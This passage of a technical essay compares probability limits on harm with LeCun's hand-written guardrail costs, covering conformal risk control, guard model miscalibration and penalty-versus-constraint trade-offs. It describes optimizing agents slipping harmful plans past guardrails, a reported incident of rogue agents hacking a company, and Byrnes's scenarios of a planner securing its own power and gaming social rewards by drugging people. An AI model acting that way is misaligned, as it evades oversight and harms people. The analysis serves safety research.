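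*Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh et al., 2026) gives an example of information that normalization can lose. A classifier gave two photographs almost the same confidence, 1.0 and 0.998. It was right about the first, but ranked the correct label for the second only 27th. Their negative free energies were 32.49 and 14.08, which separated the two cases much more clearly than the probabilities did.

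This is an advantage of energies, and a guardrail could use it as an extra alarm. But it is less reliable than the example suggests, because ordinary training doesn't constrain each input's offset and so doesn't force familiar inputs to have low energies.

The 95% means that the detector raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar inputs, so it isn't a probability of harm either. Setting it requires no examples of harm, and it doesn't determine how many unfamiliar inputs get through. Suppose that 200 of 100,000 familiar actions are harmful, and that harm is unrelated to familiarity. The detector blocks 5,000 actions, including about 10 harmful ones. Of the 95,000 that remain, about 190 are harmful, so the risk is still 0.002. Familiar actions can be harmful, as when a robot carries soup past a toddler every day for a year.

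Akhavan Attar and colleagues combine free energy with conformal prediction, a special case of conformal risk control that produces a set of labels instead of a single one. Conformal prediction scores how badly each label fits the input, and uses labelled data to find a cut-off such that the set contains the correct label with a chosen probability, such as 99%. Their method multiplies the scores by a factor that depends on the free energy, so familiar inputs get smaller sets and unfamiliar ones larger sets. On photographs of 100 kinds of object, with a 99% target, this cut the average set from 30.9 labels to 23.6 for one standard scoring method. With a 90% target, the average stayed at 3.1. The sets contained the correct label as often as the target required, with or without the energies.

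In that design the labelled data provide the guarantee and the energies make it less wasteful. This is sensible, but the guarantee only concerns how often the labels are correct. If the two labels were "harm" and "no harm", and one action in a thousand were harmful, a system that always answered "no harm" would be right 99.9% of the time, exceeding a 99% target without ever detecting a harm.

### What an average can hide

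Suppose that a guardrail must keep risk below C = 0.01, and that a large set of actions all have the same energy. Of these, 90% carry a risk of 0.1% and 10% carry a risk of 9.1%. The average is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.091 = 0.01

Under both the fitted curve and conformal risk control, these actions would just meet the limit, even though one in ten carries nine times the permitted risk. More data won't help, because the observed frequency will only get closer to 1%. The designer needs either a score that differs between the two kinds of action or a separate calibration for each kind. Separate calibration works only if someone already knows what distinguishes the two kinds and has enough labelled cases of each.

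A calibrated predictor that gives all these actions a probability of 0.01 also can't distinguish the dangerous ones. But a model of consequences might show why some of the actions are dangerous (a child is in the room, say), while a cut-off fitted to a single number uses only that number. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are suited to deciding whether to deploy a system across a population, and are less informative about whether a particular action is safe in a particular context.

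The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that the guarantee also averages over possible sets of labelled data. A designer collects only one set, and an unlucky one can produce a cut-off that is too lax for as long as the guardrail is in use. In the test with the gut images, the loss averaged 0.0987 across splits, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. If the spread was roughly symmetrical, more than 40% of the splits exceeded the target of 0.1, though part of the variation came from checking each cut-off on only 781 images.

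Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, seek a stronger guarantee for a system that keeps learning while in use. They want the risk of the deployed version to stay below the limit with, for example, 95% probability. Their method estimates the risk of every candidate version, then adds a margin for the largest underestimate likely among them. A separate margin for each candidate wouldn't be enough, because a system that picks the best-looking candidate tends to pick one whose risk has been underestimated. Their guarantee holds only as the number of rounds of data approaches infinity, so it doesn't strictly apply to the first thousand actions or the first million.

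### When an agent chooses the cases

Exchangeability is a reasonable assumption for medical images that arrive from the same clinic week after week, but a poor one for an agent that chooses its actions to achieve a goal.

Suppose that 1% of the plans a guardrail allows are harmful, and that harmful plans are always more profitable than harmless ones because they cut corners. An agent that picks an allowed plan at random causes harm 1% of the time. An agent that generates 100 allowed plans and picks the most profitable causes harm whenever at least one of them is harmful, which has probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The scores, the cut-off and the labelled data are the same in both cases.

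Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a bound on how much such a change can raise the harm rate. The bound is a sum of total variation distances, one for each labelled case. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. With 10,000 cases and a distance of 0.0001 for each, the sum is 1, which makes the bound useless. When the labelled cases are independent draws from one distribution, a simpler argument limits the rise to a single distance. Even then, if 1% of the agent's actions are of a new kind, the harm rate can rise by 0.01, which is ten times a limit of 0.001.

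If the designer knows how the distribution has changed, importance weights can correct for it, as they do when a designer samples accidents on purpose. Prinster and colleagues' method relies on the agent knowing how often a new policy would choose each action, even though it doesn't know how the world will respond. The method starts from an old policy known to be safe enough. If the old policy took some action 1% of the time and the new one would take it 5% of the time, each recorded outcome of that action counts five times. The method caps this ratio to limit how much more often the agent can choose any action than the old policy did. It raises the cap step by step and stops before the estimated risk exceeds the target.

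This method handles the problem of the optimizing agent well, but its conditions are demanding. Someone has to supply a safe policy, and the old policy must have taken the risky actions often enough for the data to show what they do. The method also needs the probability of each action under each policy, which Prinster and colleagues assume is easy to calculate. A planner that only has energies for its actions would first have to normalize them by computing a partition function for every situation, because partition functions differ between situations and don't cancel when the method pools the data.

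The tests also used much looser limits than a guardrail against serious harm would. One allowed 20% of choices to break the constraint. In another, an AI proposed sequences resembling biological molecules, and without control more than 80% of its proposals eventually violated the constraint. The method kept violations near the chosen level, and the search for good sequences went best when that level was above 60%. This control is useful for a laboratory that wants to waste fewer experiments. With a limit of 0.001, however, the bound can easily be well above the limit, because it equals the limit plus about 0.999 times a measure of how much the cap changes when one labelled case is replaced. That measure must be below about 0.001 just to keep the bound under twice the limit.

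### How many trials a small limit takes

Even with exchangeable cases, small limits need a lot of data. Nazeri and colleagues' formula, which requires 37,000 harmless futures to show that a risk is below 0.0001, also applies to real trials. It allows a 2.5% chance that a riskier system would cause no harm in that many trials. If the designer accepts a 5% chance, the usual meaning of 95% confidence for a one-sided limit, about 30,000 harmless trials are enough, because (1 − 0.0001)^30,000 ≈ 0.05. If one trial causes harm, the designer needs about 47,000 trials in total.

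Conformal risk control appears to need fewer labelled cases. If no harms occur, its formula requires 1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.0001, so 9,999 labelled cases are enough. It needs fewer because its guarantee is weaker. A system with a true risk of 0.0002, twice the limit, has about a 13% chance of causing no harm in 9,999 trials.

These are trials in which somebody let the action happen and recorded the result. Simulated futures are much cheaper, but a cut-off based on them would be only as good as the simulator. If ten kinds of action need separate cut-offs, they take ten times as many trials. Once the guardrail is running, it blocks the actions it rates as dangerous, so the log gains no new outcomes for the cases in which a wrong score would matter most.

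For common, recoverable harms such as a rude reply or a spilled drink, 30,000 labelled cases are easy to get, and using them to set the cut-off may be the best method available. But nobody can run 30,000 trials of an action that might cause a disaster.

### Guard models

Normalized outputs have these problems too. The most widely used guardrails today are guard models, language models trained to label a user's prompt or a chatbot's answer as safe or unsafe. A guard model scores the words "safe" and "unsafe", and a partition function with two terms turns the scores into exactly normalized probabilities.

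In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether nine guard models are calibrated, using 12 public benchmarks. They measured expected calibration error, which groups a guard's verdicts by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. A guard that is always 95% confident but right only 80% of the time has an error of 15%.

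The best guard for prompts, WildGuard, had an average error of 14.4%, and the best for answers, MD-Judge, had 11.4%. The worst averages were about 28% for both tasks. Most of the guards were overconfident, and the errors varied a lot with the data. The first version of Llama-Guard had an error of 9% on one set of prompts and 68% on another. A guard based on the Mistral model had an error of 3% on answers written by one chatbot and 30% on answers by another. On prompts designed to trick chatbots, WildGuard classified very well but had an error of 34.9%.

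Liu and colleagues found one likely cause by replacing chatbots' answers with a single blank space, which can't be harmful. On average, Llama-Guard3 gave the blank answer a 63% probability of being safe after a safe prompt and 16% after an unsafe one. Its rating depended largely on the prompt, even though it was meant to rate the answer.

They also tried to repair the guards with labelled data, which directly tests this section's objection. They fitted temperature scaling, a relative of Platt scaling that adjusts only the unit of the scores, on one small benchmark. Llama-Guard's error fell from 20.5% to 9.4% on that benchmark, but only to 66.7% on the benchmark where it had been 68.1%. MD-Judge's average error rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. A correction learned from one kind of case didn't carry over reliably to others, even though no agent was trying to exploit the guards' mistakes.

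Later work has improved on these numbers, but calibration errors remain. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes a training method that reduced the calibration error of Llama Guard models by 35 to 40%, but versions of Llama Guard 3 still had errors of 23 to 29% on a benchmark of chatbot answers. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared 13 guards on seven benchmarks that they had not used to train their own guard, LLaDA-Guard. Average errors ranged from 8.75% for LLaDA-Guard to 25.77%. LLaDA-Guard hides parts of a text and measures how well it can reconstruct them, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe.

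LLaDA-Guard turns this comparison into a probability with a formula that treats safe and unsafe texts as equally common. For a guardrail with a small C, this assumption matters more than the calibration error. If only one text in 1,000 is unsafe, a text that fits both labels equally well has a 0.001 chance of being unsafe, but the formula gives 0.5. When the formula gives 0.99, the actual chance is about 0.09. Lek and colleagues use the score mainly to decide which label fits better, where the assumption is less of a problem.

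In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) at Microsoft instead trained separate models to predict whether a guardrail's verdict was correct. They tested them on each of 13 datasets after leaving that dataset out of the training. Before any correction, the best combination had an average calibration error of 20.6%. Its normalized scores were still useful for ranking, as energies are, because a correct verdict scored higher than a wrong one about 78% of the time. Faulkner and colleagues advise using such scores to decide which verdicts need a second look, and warn against reading them as estimates of accuracy.

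Better calibration is possible. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that adding a calibration penalty to training made a confidence threshold transfer better to unfamiliar settings, such as the actions of AI agents. According to *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guard for images and text had a calibration error of only 4.3%, which a single temperature reduced to 1.5%. A guard that reasoned before answering gave much less useful probabilities, because 99.8% of its scores were stuck at zero or one, which left almost no room to adjust the threshold.

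Even 1.5% is large next to a limit of 0.001. If one text in 1,000 were harmful, a useless guard that confidently called every text safe would have an error of just 0.1%. To evaluate a guardrail with a small C, researchers would need to check how often harm occurs among the cases the guard rates near C, and the published averages don't show this.

### Leaving room for error

If the estimates can be wrong, the guardrail needs a margin. Bengio and colleagues discuss this in their 2026 paper, where the predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior. They want the predictor to have "epistemic caution", meaning that it rarely gives a probability near 0 or 1 when the posterior is less extreme. For example, it fails on a question if it gives a probability below 0.01 when the posterior is above 0.02. (The designer can choose other levels, as long as the lower is half the higher, and a matching condition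 applies near 1.) They prove that such failures become ever rarer as training continues, if the predictor approaches the posterior on the questions it will actually face.

The result depends mostly on that assumption, and it is again about averages. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, the predictor may be overconfident on some rare questions, and they suggest wide confidence intervals where safety is at stake. An agent looking for profitable plans could cause such questions to come up often.

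Under their rule, if the estimate is within some margin of the posterior, the guardrail should allow an action only when the estimate plus the margin is below C. With C = 0.01 and a margin of 0.002, it can allow actions with estimates below 0.008. There is still a small chance that the error is larger than the margin.

With C = 0.01 and a possible error of 0.02, the guardrail can clear an action only if the estimated probability of harm is below −0.01. Probabilities can't be negative, so it can't clear any action, even a perfectly safe one. The calibration errors of guard models measure something slightly different, since they compare confidence with outcomes and average over many cases. But if a guard's typical error near the threshold were even 1.5%, the guardrail still couldn't clear any action.

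A relative margin would be much more practical. If a designer knew that the true probability was at most 16 times the estimate, a guardrail with C = 0.01 could allow any action with an estimate below about 0.0006. Yang and colleagues reached roughly 16-fold accuracy for rare words in a small language model.

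## Can hand-written cost terms stand in for a risk estimate?

Small probabilities of harm are hard to estimate and slow to check, so a safety mechanism that didn't need them would be welcome. LeCun has proposed a mechanism that appears not to need them. Engineers write cost terms for the states of the world that a system should avoid, and the system searches for a plan with a low total cost.

### How the planner works

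*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes an agent with six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts the states that would follow from a sequence of actions. A cost module gives each state a number, which LeCun calls an energy, that measures the agent's "discomfort". An actor proposes actions, a short-term memory stores past and predicted states with their costs, and a "configurator" sets up the other modules for the task.

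The cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired, and covers such things as extreme heat, mechanical overload and the handling of dangerous tools. The critic is a trained network that predicts future intrinsic costs, so that the agent doesn't have to simulate everything far ahead. The total is a weighted sum:

C(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

Here s is a state, the ICᵢ are the intrinsic terms, the TCⱼ are the critic's terms, and the u's and v's are weights. The configurator can change the weights to focus the agent on different subgoals at different times. The intrinsic terms themselves stay fixed, because LeCun wants to keep the agent from drifting toward bad behavior.

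To plan, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the resulting states, and the cost module adds up their costs. The actor then revises the sequence repeatedly until the total is low. The agent carries out the first action or the first few, then plans again. Control engineers have long used this procedure, which they call model-predictive control. In LeCun's version, the agent learns the world model and part of the cost.

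In later talks LeCun sorts the costs by purpose. A task objective measures how far the agent is from its goal, and guardrail objectives penalize unsafe states. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) applies the guardrail costs to every state along the predicted trajectory. If the robot with the hot soup considers a plan in which it scalds someone halfway across the kitchen, the scald adds to the plan's total cost even though the soup reaches the table. The guardrail terms are "immutable", and a system that plans at several levels of detail has separate guardrail terms for each level.

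### The case for "safe by construction"

LeCun objects to language models because they produce an answer one token at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, that is about 37%. (The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one.) He thinks fine-tuning can't fix this. A planner instead works out the consequences of an action before taking it, and the safety terms apply when it chooses the action.

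In *Objective-Driven AI*, a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) concluded that minimizing costs "gives guarantees" and that such a system would not need fine-tuning on human feedback. In a 2024 talk, he claimed that guardrail objectives can make systems "safe by construction". But he relies on testing as well as design. In the slides of both talks, he writes that engineers will solve the alignment problem by trial and error, testing systems in isolation.

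He has kept to this position in 2026. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes his warning that almost no current AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, which "might be dangerous". Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about recent incidents with rogue agents, including the July hack of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed leaky test environments and poor oversight. He said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked. Later in October, he told an audience in Seoul that better system architecture and safety engineering can control such risks, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), a Chinese news report.

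His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion, so it has the money to try. It plans to work in fields where safety matters a great deal, such as industrial process control, robotics and healthcare.

Much of this is sensible. A system that predicts consequences can avoid an accident that nobody trained it to avoid. Engineers can read a written cost term, but not a tendency encoded in a network's weights. If the term never changes, a user also can't persuade the system to drop it.

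However, the guarantee covers only the total cost, not the size of any one term. If the search succeeds completely, no other plan has a lower total, but a plan with a high guardrail cost can still be chosen if its task cost is low enough. Similarly, the lowest energy in LeCun's 2006 tutorial identifies the best answer without showing that it is a good one.

LeCun has compared the safety he expects to that of airplanes, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. The comparison arguably favors Bengio, because aviation's numerical standard of one in a billion is a limit on a probability.

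### What a fixed weight does to risk

LeCun also points out that people have plenty of experience designing objectives for humans and "superhuman entities", by which he means making laws. Laws include fines as well as prohibitions, and a weighted cost term works like a fine. A company that expects to gain more from breaking a rule than it expects to pay in fines may decide to break it.

Suppose an action brings a gain g (a reduction in the task cost), causes harm with probability p, and the designer has put a penalty of λ on harm. A planner that minimizes the average total cost takes the action when

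g > λp, or p < g/λ

The maximum risk allowed is g/λ, which grows with the gain g. With λ = 100, a gain of 1 permits a 1% risk and a gain of 20 permits a 20% risk.

| Gain | Risk tolerated at λ = 100 | λ that would hold the risk to 1% | λ that would hold it to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 5% | 500 | 5,000 |
| 20 | 20% | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 150 | Any, including certain harm | 15,000 | 150,000 |

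This is the weather forecasters' rule again, with the forgone gain as the cost of blocking the action. If a harm costs 100, a gain of 20 offsets a 20% chance of it, so the planner is behaving correctly if λ measures the whole loss and the people at risk accept the trade. But someone who sets a limit on the risk of scalding a child doesn't usually want it to rise twentyfold when the dinner guests are important.

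The gain is also the planner's own estimate, so a planner that overestimates a gain tenfold tolerates ten times the risk. If an engineer switches the task cost from seconds of delivery time to milliseconds, every gain becomes 1,000 times larger, and so does the tolerated risk, unless someone also changes λ. Bengio's rule has neither problem, because the gain doesn't appear in it.

The obvious remedy is to set λ separately for each task. For a single action, λ = g/C gives the right cut-off, but a planner chooses among many plans, and the λ it needs depends on how their gains and harm probabilities differ. Suppose the robot can carry the soup slowly, at medium speed or fast, with gains of 10, 12 and 15 and harm probabilities of 0.0005, 0.005 and 0.02. It goes fast if λ is 100 and at medium speed if λ is 300. Only the slow plan meets a limit of 0.001, and the robot chooses it only if λ is above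 (12 − 10)/(0.005 − 0.0005), or about 444. For a more urgent delivery, with gains ten times as large, λ would have to be above about 4,444.

To calculate either number, the designer needs the probability of harm for each plan. Comparing those probabilities with 0.001 is simpler than searching for the λ that gives the same result. The designer could instead choose one very large λ for every task, but then the robot may refuse errands that are well within the limit, and a large enough gain will still outweigh the penalty.

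The calculation so far favors cost terms because it assumes that the planner averages the penalty over the possible outcomes, which already requires their probabilities. A planner that predicts only one future applies either the whole penalty or none of it.

### Limits instead of penalties

Training a neural network raises the same choice between penalties and limits. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that when a requirement is non-negotiable, adding it to the objective with a fixed weight is often the wrong default. They compare two problems:

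- minimize f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ ε
- minimize f(x) + c·g(x)

Here f measures how badly the system does its task, g measures what the requirement restricts, ε is the permitted level, and c is a fixed coefficient like λ. If both functions are convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), some value of c generally gives the same answer as the limit. Otherwise there may be no such value. In their example, x lies between 0 and π/2, and the aim is to minimize cos x while keeping sin x at or below ε, where ε is between 0 and 1. If c is below 1, the best x is π/2, where sin x = 1, which breaks the limit. If c is above 1, the best x is 0, which satisfies the limit but gives the worst possible value of cos x. No value of c gives the right answer, which is the x between these two where sin x = ε.

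The same thing can happen to the robot. Suppose it can wait, with no gain and no risk, take a slow route with a gain of 4 and a risk of 0.0009, or take a quick route with a gain of 10 and a risk of 0.002. Under a risk limit of 0.001, it should take the slow route. If the robot instead subtracts a penalty of λ times the risk from the gain, the slow route beats waiting only when λ is below about 4,444, and beats the quick route only when λ is above about 5,455. No λ meets both conditions, so the robot either waits or takes the quick route, which exceeds the limit.

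Even where a suitable coefficient exists, finding it can take a lot of work. Ramirez and colleagues describe a network that had to have at least half of its parameters set to zero. Tuning the penalty took seven full training runs, while a method that works with the limit directly can do it in one. In another experiment, a classifier had to give one of two classes an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude, and none brought the average close to 70%. The 14 smallest left it between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more.

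Ramirez and colleagues also tested the Lagrangian approach, which raises the coefficient during training while the network violates the limit and lowers it when the network is well within the limit. The user chooses only how fast the coefficient changes. Of 20 speeds tested on the same grid, 15 hit the target, and the classifier was right 84% of the time, against 74% with the nearest fixed coefficient. Adjusting the coefficient made each run about 5% slower. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might well have found a fixed coefficient that works. They also note that the Lagrangian approach can oscillate, and that a network can meet a limit on its training data but violate it on new data.

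Ramirez and colleagues also argue that stating a limit improves accountability, and their argument applies especially strongly to safety systems. Others can check whether a system meets a stated limit, and anyone who relaxes the limit has to do so openly. Lowering a penalty coefficient can relax the requirement just as much but pass for routine tuning.

Their experiments concern training, where each wrong coefficient wastes a whole run. A planner could avoid much of that waste by adjusting λ many times before each action. But it would have to check whether its current plan breaks the limit, and if the limit is on risk, that check requires the plan's probability of harm.

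In constrained reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximize its reward while keeping its average cost below a set level. If the cost is 1 when a specified harm occurs and 0 otherwise, the average cost is the probability of that harm, so the set level is a limit on a probability. Ramirez and colleagues cite Safe RLHF, a method of this kind that sets safety thresholds when training language models. However, it averages the cost over all the situations in training, and this average, like those in conformal risk control, can hide individual actions that are far too risky.

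Chance-constrained planning, an established branch of control engineering, comes closer to Bengio's rule. The planner picks the plan with the lowest task cost among those whose probability of harm is at most C. The task cost can stay in arbitrary units because it only ranks the permitted plans. With C = 0.001, the planner takes the slow route. I think this is the most promising way to combine the two programs, since it uses energies to choose between plans and a probability to limit harm. A planner that searches hard for low-cost plans will tend to find ones whose risk it has underestimated, so a separate check on the chosen plan would still be useful.

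It isn't clear whether LeCun intends a weighted sum of costs or constraints. The 2022 paper uses a weighted sum. AMI Labs' phrase "subject to safety guardrails" is how engineers would describe a constraint, and LeCun's 2026 slides at Brown say that guardrail objectives "implement safety constraints", but they don't specify how. If AMI Labs builds real constraints, the problem with g/λ disappears, but someone still has to decide which quantity to constrain when the outcome is uncertain.

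### Infinite costs

A designer might give a forbidden state an infinite cost so that no gain can outweigh it. This would work if the world model could predict the future with certainty, and it does work for anything the agent fully controls. For example, a rule against carrying soup hotter than 40 °C prevents scalds without needing any probabilities. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) includes "violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints" in the intrinsic cost. Hard rules of this kind can be very good safety measures.

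An infinite cost on a forbidden state stops being useful when the state is an uncertain consequence of a plan. A plan with even a one-in-a-trillion chance of ending in a scald has an infinite average cost. Practically every plan carries some such chance, including standing still with the pot, because somebody could walk into the robot. All these plans then have the same infinite cost, so the planner can't distinguish a one-in-a-trillion risk from a 50% risk.

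A planner can avoid this by evaluating only the single future that its world model predicts. The cost is infinite if that future contains a scald and zero if it doesn't. But if a plan has a 40% chance of scalding someone, the most likely future is harmless, so the plan's cost is zero.

Between these extremes, the planner could sample 100 futures and reject the plan if any of them contains a scald. A plan with a risk of 0.001 would pass about 90% of the time and one with a risk of 0.01 about 37% of the time. The number of samples then determines how much risk the planner tolerates, as C did, but with a less sharp cutoff, and it does so correctly only if futures are sampled with the right frequencies. Searching over many plans also makes it more likely that a risky one passes. A plan with a 5% risk has about a 0.6% chance of passing, so a planner that tries 500 such plans, with new samples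 for each, can expect about three to pass.

In the 2024 talk, LeCun also suggests planning for the worst of a set of plausible futures. This works well when physics limits what can happen, as when a car keeps enough distance to stop however hard the driver in front brakes. Without such a limit, the designer has to decide which futures belong in the set. A robot that plans for a ceiling collapse never moves, so the designer has to leave out futures that are too unlikely to worry about, and setting that threshold requires probabilities. The same problem arises in Bengio's 2024 paper, where the plausible set contains theories instead of futures and the posterior is used to choose which ones to keep.

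Infinite costs also make LeCun's preferred search method hard to use. He wants every module to be differentiable so that the actor can follow the slope of the cost toward a better plan, but a cost that jumps from zero to infinity has no useful slope. LeCun acknowledges that jumps in the cost may call for other search methods. An engineer who wants to keep the slope would replace the infinite cost with a steep but finite penalty, and would then have to choose λ again.

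### When a prediction averages two futures

A single predicted future can be worse than incomplete, because it may be one that could never happen. Suppose a self-driving car on a three-lane road approaches a van that is about to stop in either the left lane or the right lane, with equal chance. Call the middle of the left lane −1 and the middle of the right lane +1, so that each lane is 1 unit wide. A model that has to predict one position m, and learns by minimizing the squared error, has an average error of

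½(m + 1)² + ½(m − 1)² = m² + 1

This is smallest at m = 0, in the middle lane, where the van will never stop. We could add a guardrail cost, even an infinite one, for coming within half a lane's width (0.5) of the van's predicted position. But a car in the left lane is one unit away, so the guardrail cost is zero and the planner treats that lane as clear, even though the chance of a collision there is one half.

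LeCun discusses this problem in his 2022 paper, where he notes that early video predictors produced blurry images when they couldn't represent several outcomes. His solution is a latent variable, an extra input z that represents whatever can't be known in advance. In his example, a car reaches a fork in the road, and z determines whether it turns left or right. The model makes one prediction for each value of z, so the guardrail cost applies to one future with the van in the left lane and another with the van in the right lane. Meta AI's summary of the design gives the similar example of a driver who slows down at an intersection because another car might not stop.

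So LeCun's design can represent several futures, but it also needs a way to weight them. Its two predictions are the same whether the van stops in the left lane half the time or once in ten million approaches, yet the car should stay out of that lane in the first case and can probably use it in the second.

LeCun uses probabilities to weight the possible values of z. During training, a term called a regularizer penalizes the model for relying too much on z. During planning, the agent draws values of z from a Gibbs distribution based on that regularizer. LeCun writes that ideally the regularizer would represent the logarithm of a prior probability. If the penalties were 0 for "left" and 2 for "right", the probabilities would be 0.88 and 0.12 at β = 1.

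This part of LeCun's program is much closer to Bengio's than the advice to abandon probabilistic models suggests. But normalized probabilities aren't necessarily calibrated. The regularizer is mainly meant to limit how much information z carries, not to match how often vans stop on the left. LeCun also allows the distribution to be a fixed bell curve or to come from the configurator. The configurator would be a poor source for a guardrail, because the module that sets the goals would then influence the estimated probability of an accident.

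The number of futures is another obstacle. Two possibilities at each of 20 steps give 2^20, or about a million, futures, and LeCun proposes to search only some of them. A search that keeps the likely futures will drop rare accidents. Meta AI's summary says the part of the system that turns observations into an abstract description may also leave out details that are hard to predict. A cost term can't penalize anything missing from that description. Whether a child will run into the kitchen is hard to predict, though the description would presumably still include the child, because training also pushes it to keep as much information as possible.

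Once the agent has several weighted futures, LeCun suggests minimizing either the average cost or, to reduce risk, a mixture of its average and variance. If harm has a cost of 100 and the variance has a weight of 0.01, the total penalty is 100p + 100p(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. The planner then accepts a risk of about 0.5% for a gain of 1 and 10.6% for a gain of 20. This is about half the risk it accepts when it minimizes average cost alone, and the risk still grows with the gain. A larger weight can make certain harm score better than possible harm. At a weight of 0.05, the penalty is 175 for a 50% chance of harm but only 100 for certain harm, because a certain outcome has no variance.

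LeCun's safety case depends on solving two problems that he listed as unsolved in both 2023 and 2024. The first is planning under uncertainty. The second is planning with inaccurate world models, with the aim of "preventing bad plans in uncertain parts of the space".

### Costs that add up to a probability

Cost terms can enforce a fixed limit on risk if the designer chooses them to be logarithms of probabilities. Let p_t be the chance that harm occurs at step t, given that none has occurred so far, and let the cost of that step be

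−log(1 − p_t)

The probability of completing the plan without harm is the product of the factors (1 − p_t). The costs are the negative logarithms of these factors, so they sum to −log P(no harm). The steps don't have to be independent, because each p_t is already conditional on what came before. A 1% limit on the total risk becomes a limit of −log 0.99, or about 0.01005, on the total cost.

| Step | Chance of harm | Cost |
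|---|---|---|
| Lift the pot | 0.002 | 0.00200 |
| Cross the kitchen | 0.005 | 0.00501 |
| Set the pot down | 0.003 | 0.00300 |
| Whole plan | 0.00997 | 0.01002 |

The plan just passes. If setting the pot down had a risk of 0.004, the total would be 0.01102 and the plan would fail.

These costs fit LeCun's architecture well. They add up along the trajectory, as his guardrail costs do, and engineers can fix the formula in advance. The cost is infinite only for a step that is certain to cause harm, while a step with a risk of one in a trillion has a cost of about one trillionth. LeCun's formula for language models has the same form, since the negative logarithm of (1 − e)^n is n times −log(1 − e), a fixed cost for each token. His paper also describes the architecture as a factor graph, a standard way of multiplying factors together, in which the costs are the factors' logarithms. Such factors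 don't have to be probabilities, but here each one is the probability that a step causes no harm.

The sum has to remain under its own limit. If the designer instead adds it to the task cost with a weight of 100, the planner again trades risk against task gain. For a gain of g, it allows a risk of up to 1 − exp(−g/100), which is 1.0% for a gain of 1 and 18% for a gain of 20.

The planner also has to average over possible futures before it takes the logarithm. In the van example, driving in the left lane leads to a certain crash in half of the futures. Averaging the probabilities first gives 0.5 and a cost of 0.69, while averaging the costs gives infinity. Averaging the costs is more cautious, but it would let a single future with a certain crash block the plan, even if that future had a probability of one in a billion. This brings back the problem with infinite costs.

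The planner still needs values for the p_t, and the critic module in LeCun's design could in principle supply them. The critic learns to predict later intrinsic costs from stored states. The simplest training rule in the 2022 paper penalizes the square of its error, which is lowest on average when the critic predicts the average outcome. For a yes-or-no variable, that average is the probability, so it is the right thing to predict here, although it was wrong for the van's position. Suppose one intrinsic cost term is 0 until the specified harm occurs and 1 ever after. The critic's best prediction of that term at the end of the plan is then the probability of harm, which the planner can compare directly with C.

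The designer would have written the harm term by hand, perhaps wrongly, but the number that the planner compares with the limit would come from data. The critic's memory would have to contain enough harms in the right proportions, or imagined harms from a world model that predicts their frequency correctly. Squared error gives an even weaker training signal for rare events than log loss does. If the true risk is 0.001 and the critic predicts zero, its average loss is only one millionth higher than if it had predicted 0.001.

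## What happens when the definition of harm is wrong?

A guardrail can accurately estimate the probability of harm as defined, even when that definition is wrong. More data and computation can correct an inaccurate estimate, but they can't correct the definition, because the data is labeled according to it.

Suppose a designer defines H as "hot soup touches a person's skin", and the robot plans to shut a toddler in the pantry while it crosses the kitchen. The estimated probability of H is 0.0001 and perfectly calibrated, so the guardrail allows the plan. The frequency of H over a million such trips would match the estimate, but it would not reveal the harm to the toddler, because H does not include being locked in a pantry.

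### What a hard-wired cost has to recognize

LeCun's planner depends just as much on what its designers wrote down. The intrinsic costs in his 2022 paper cover physical dangers, the equivalents of hunger (a low battery), pain and curiosity, and social drives such as finding people's praise rewarding and their pain unpleasant. Steven Byrnes, who works on how to give AI systems safe motivations, examined these costs in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023).

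Byrnes argues first that several of the terms work against human control. If a low battery is penalized and the system predicts that people might not recharge it, it can reduce the expected penalty by securing its own power supply. Removing the hunger term wouldn't solve this, because almost any goal, including designing a better solar cell, gives a capable planner similar reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence. Byrnes argues that people can be good colleagues even though they get hungry because most of them have kindness as a separate motive, so a great deal depends on the social terms.

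LeCun describes those terms in a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how engineers would build them. In his version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate it from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether nearby humans are joyful, whether the robot is in human company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain. Engineers train a neural network on a weighted average of the ratings, with a negative weight for pain, then freeze the network and install it in the cost module.

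Byrnes imagines an AI that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin drips, so that they thank it deliriously and endlessly. This outcome could get the highest scores on the first four questions and register no pain. He offers it as one of countless cases the network could score wrongly, not as a prediction.

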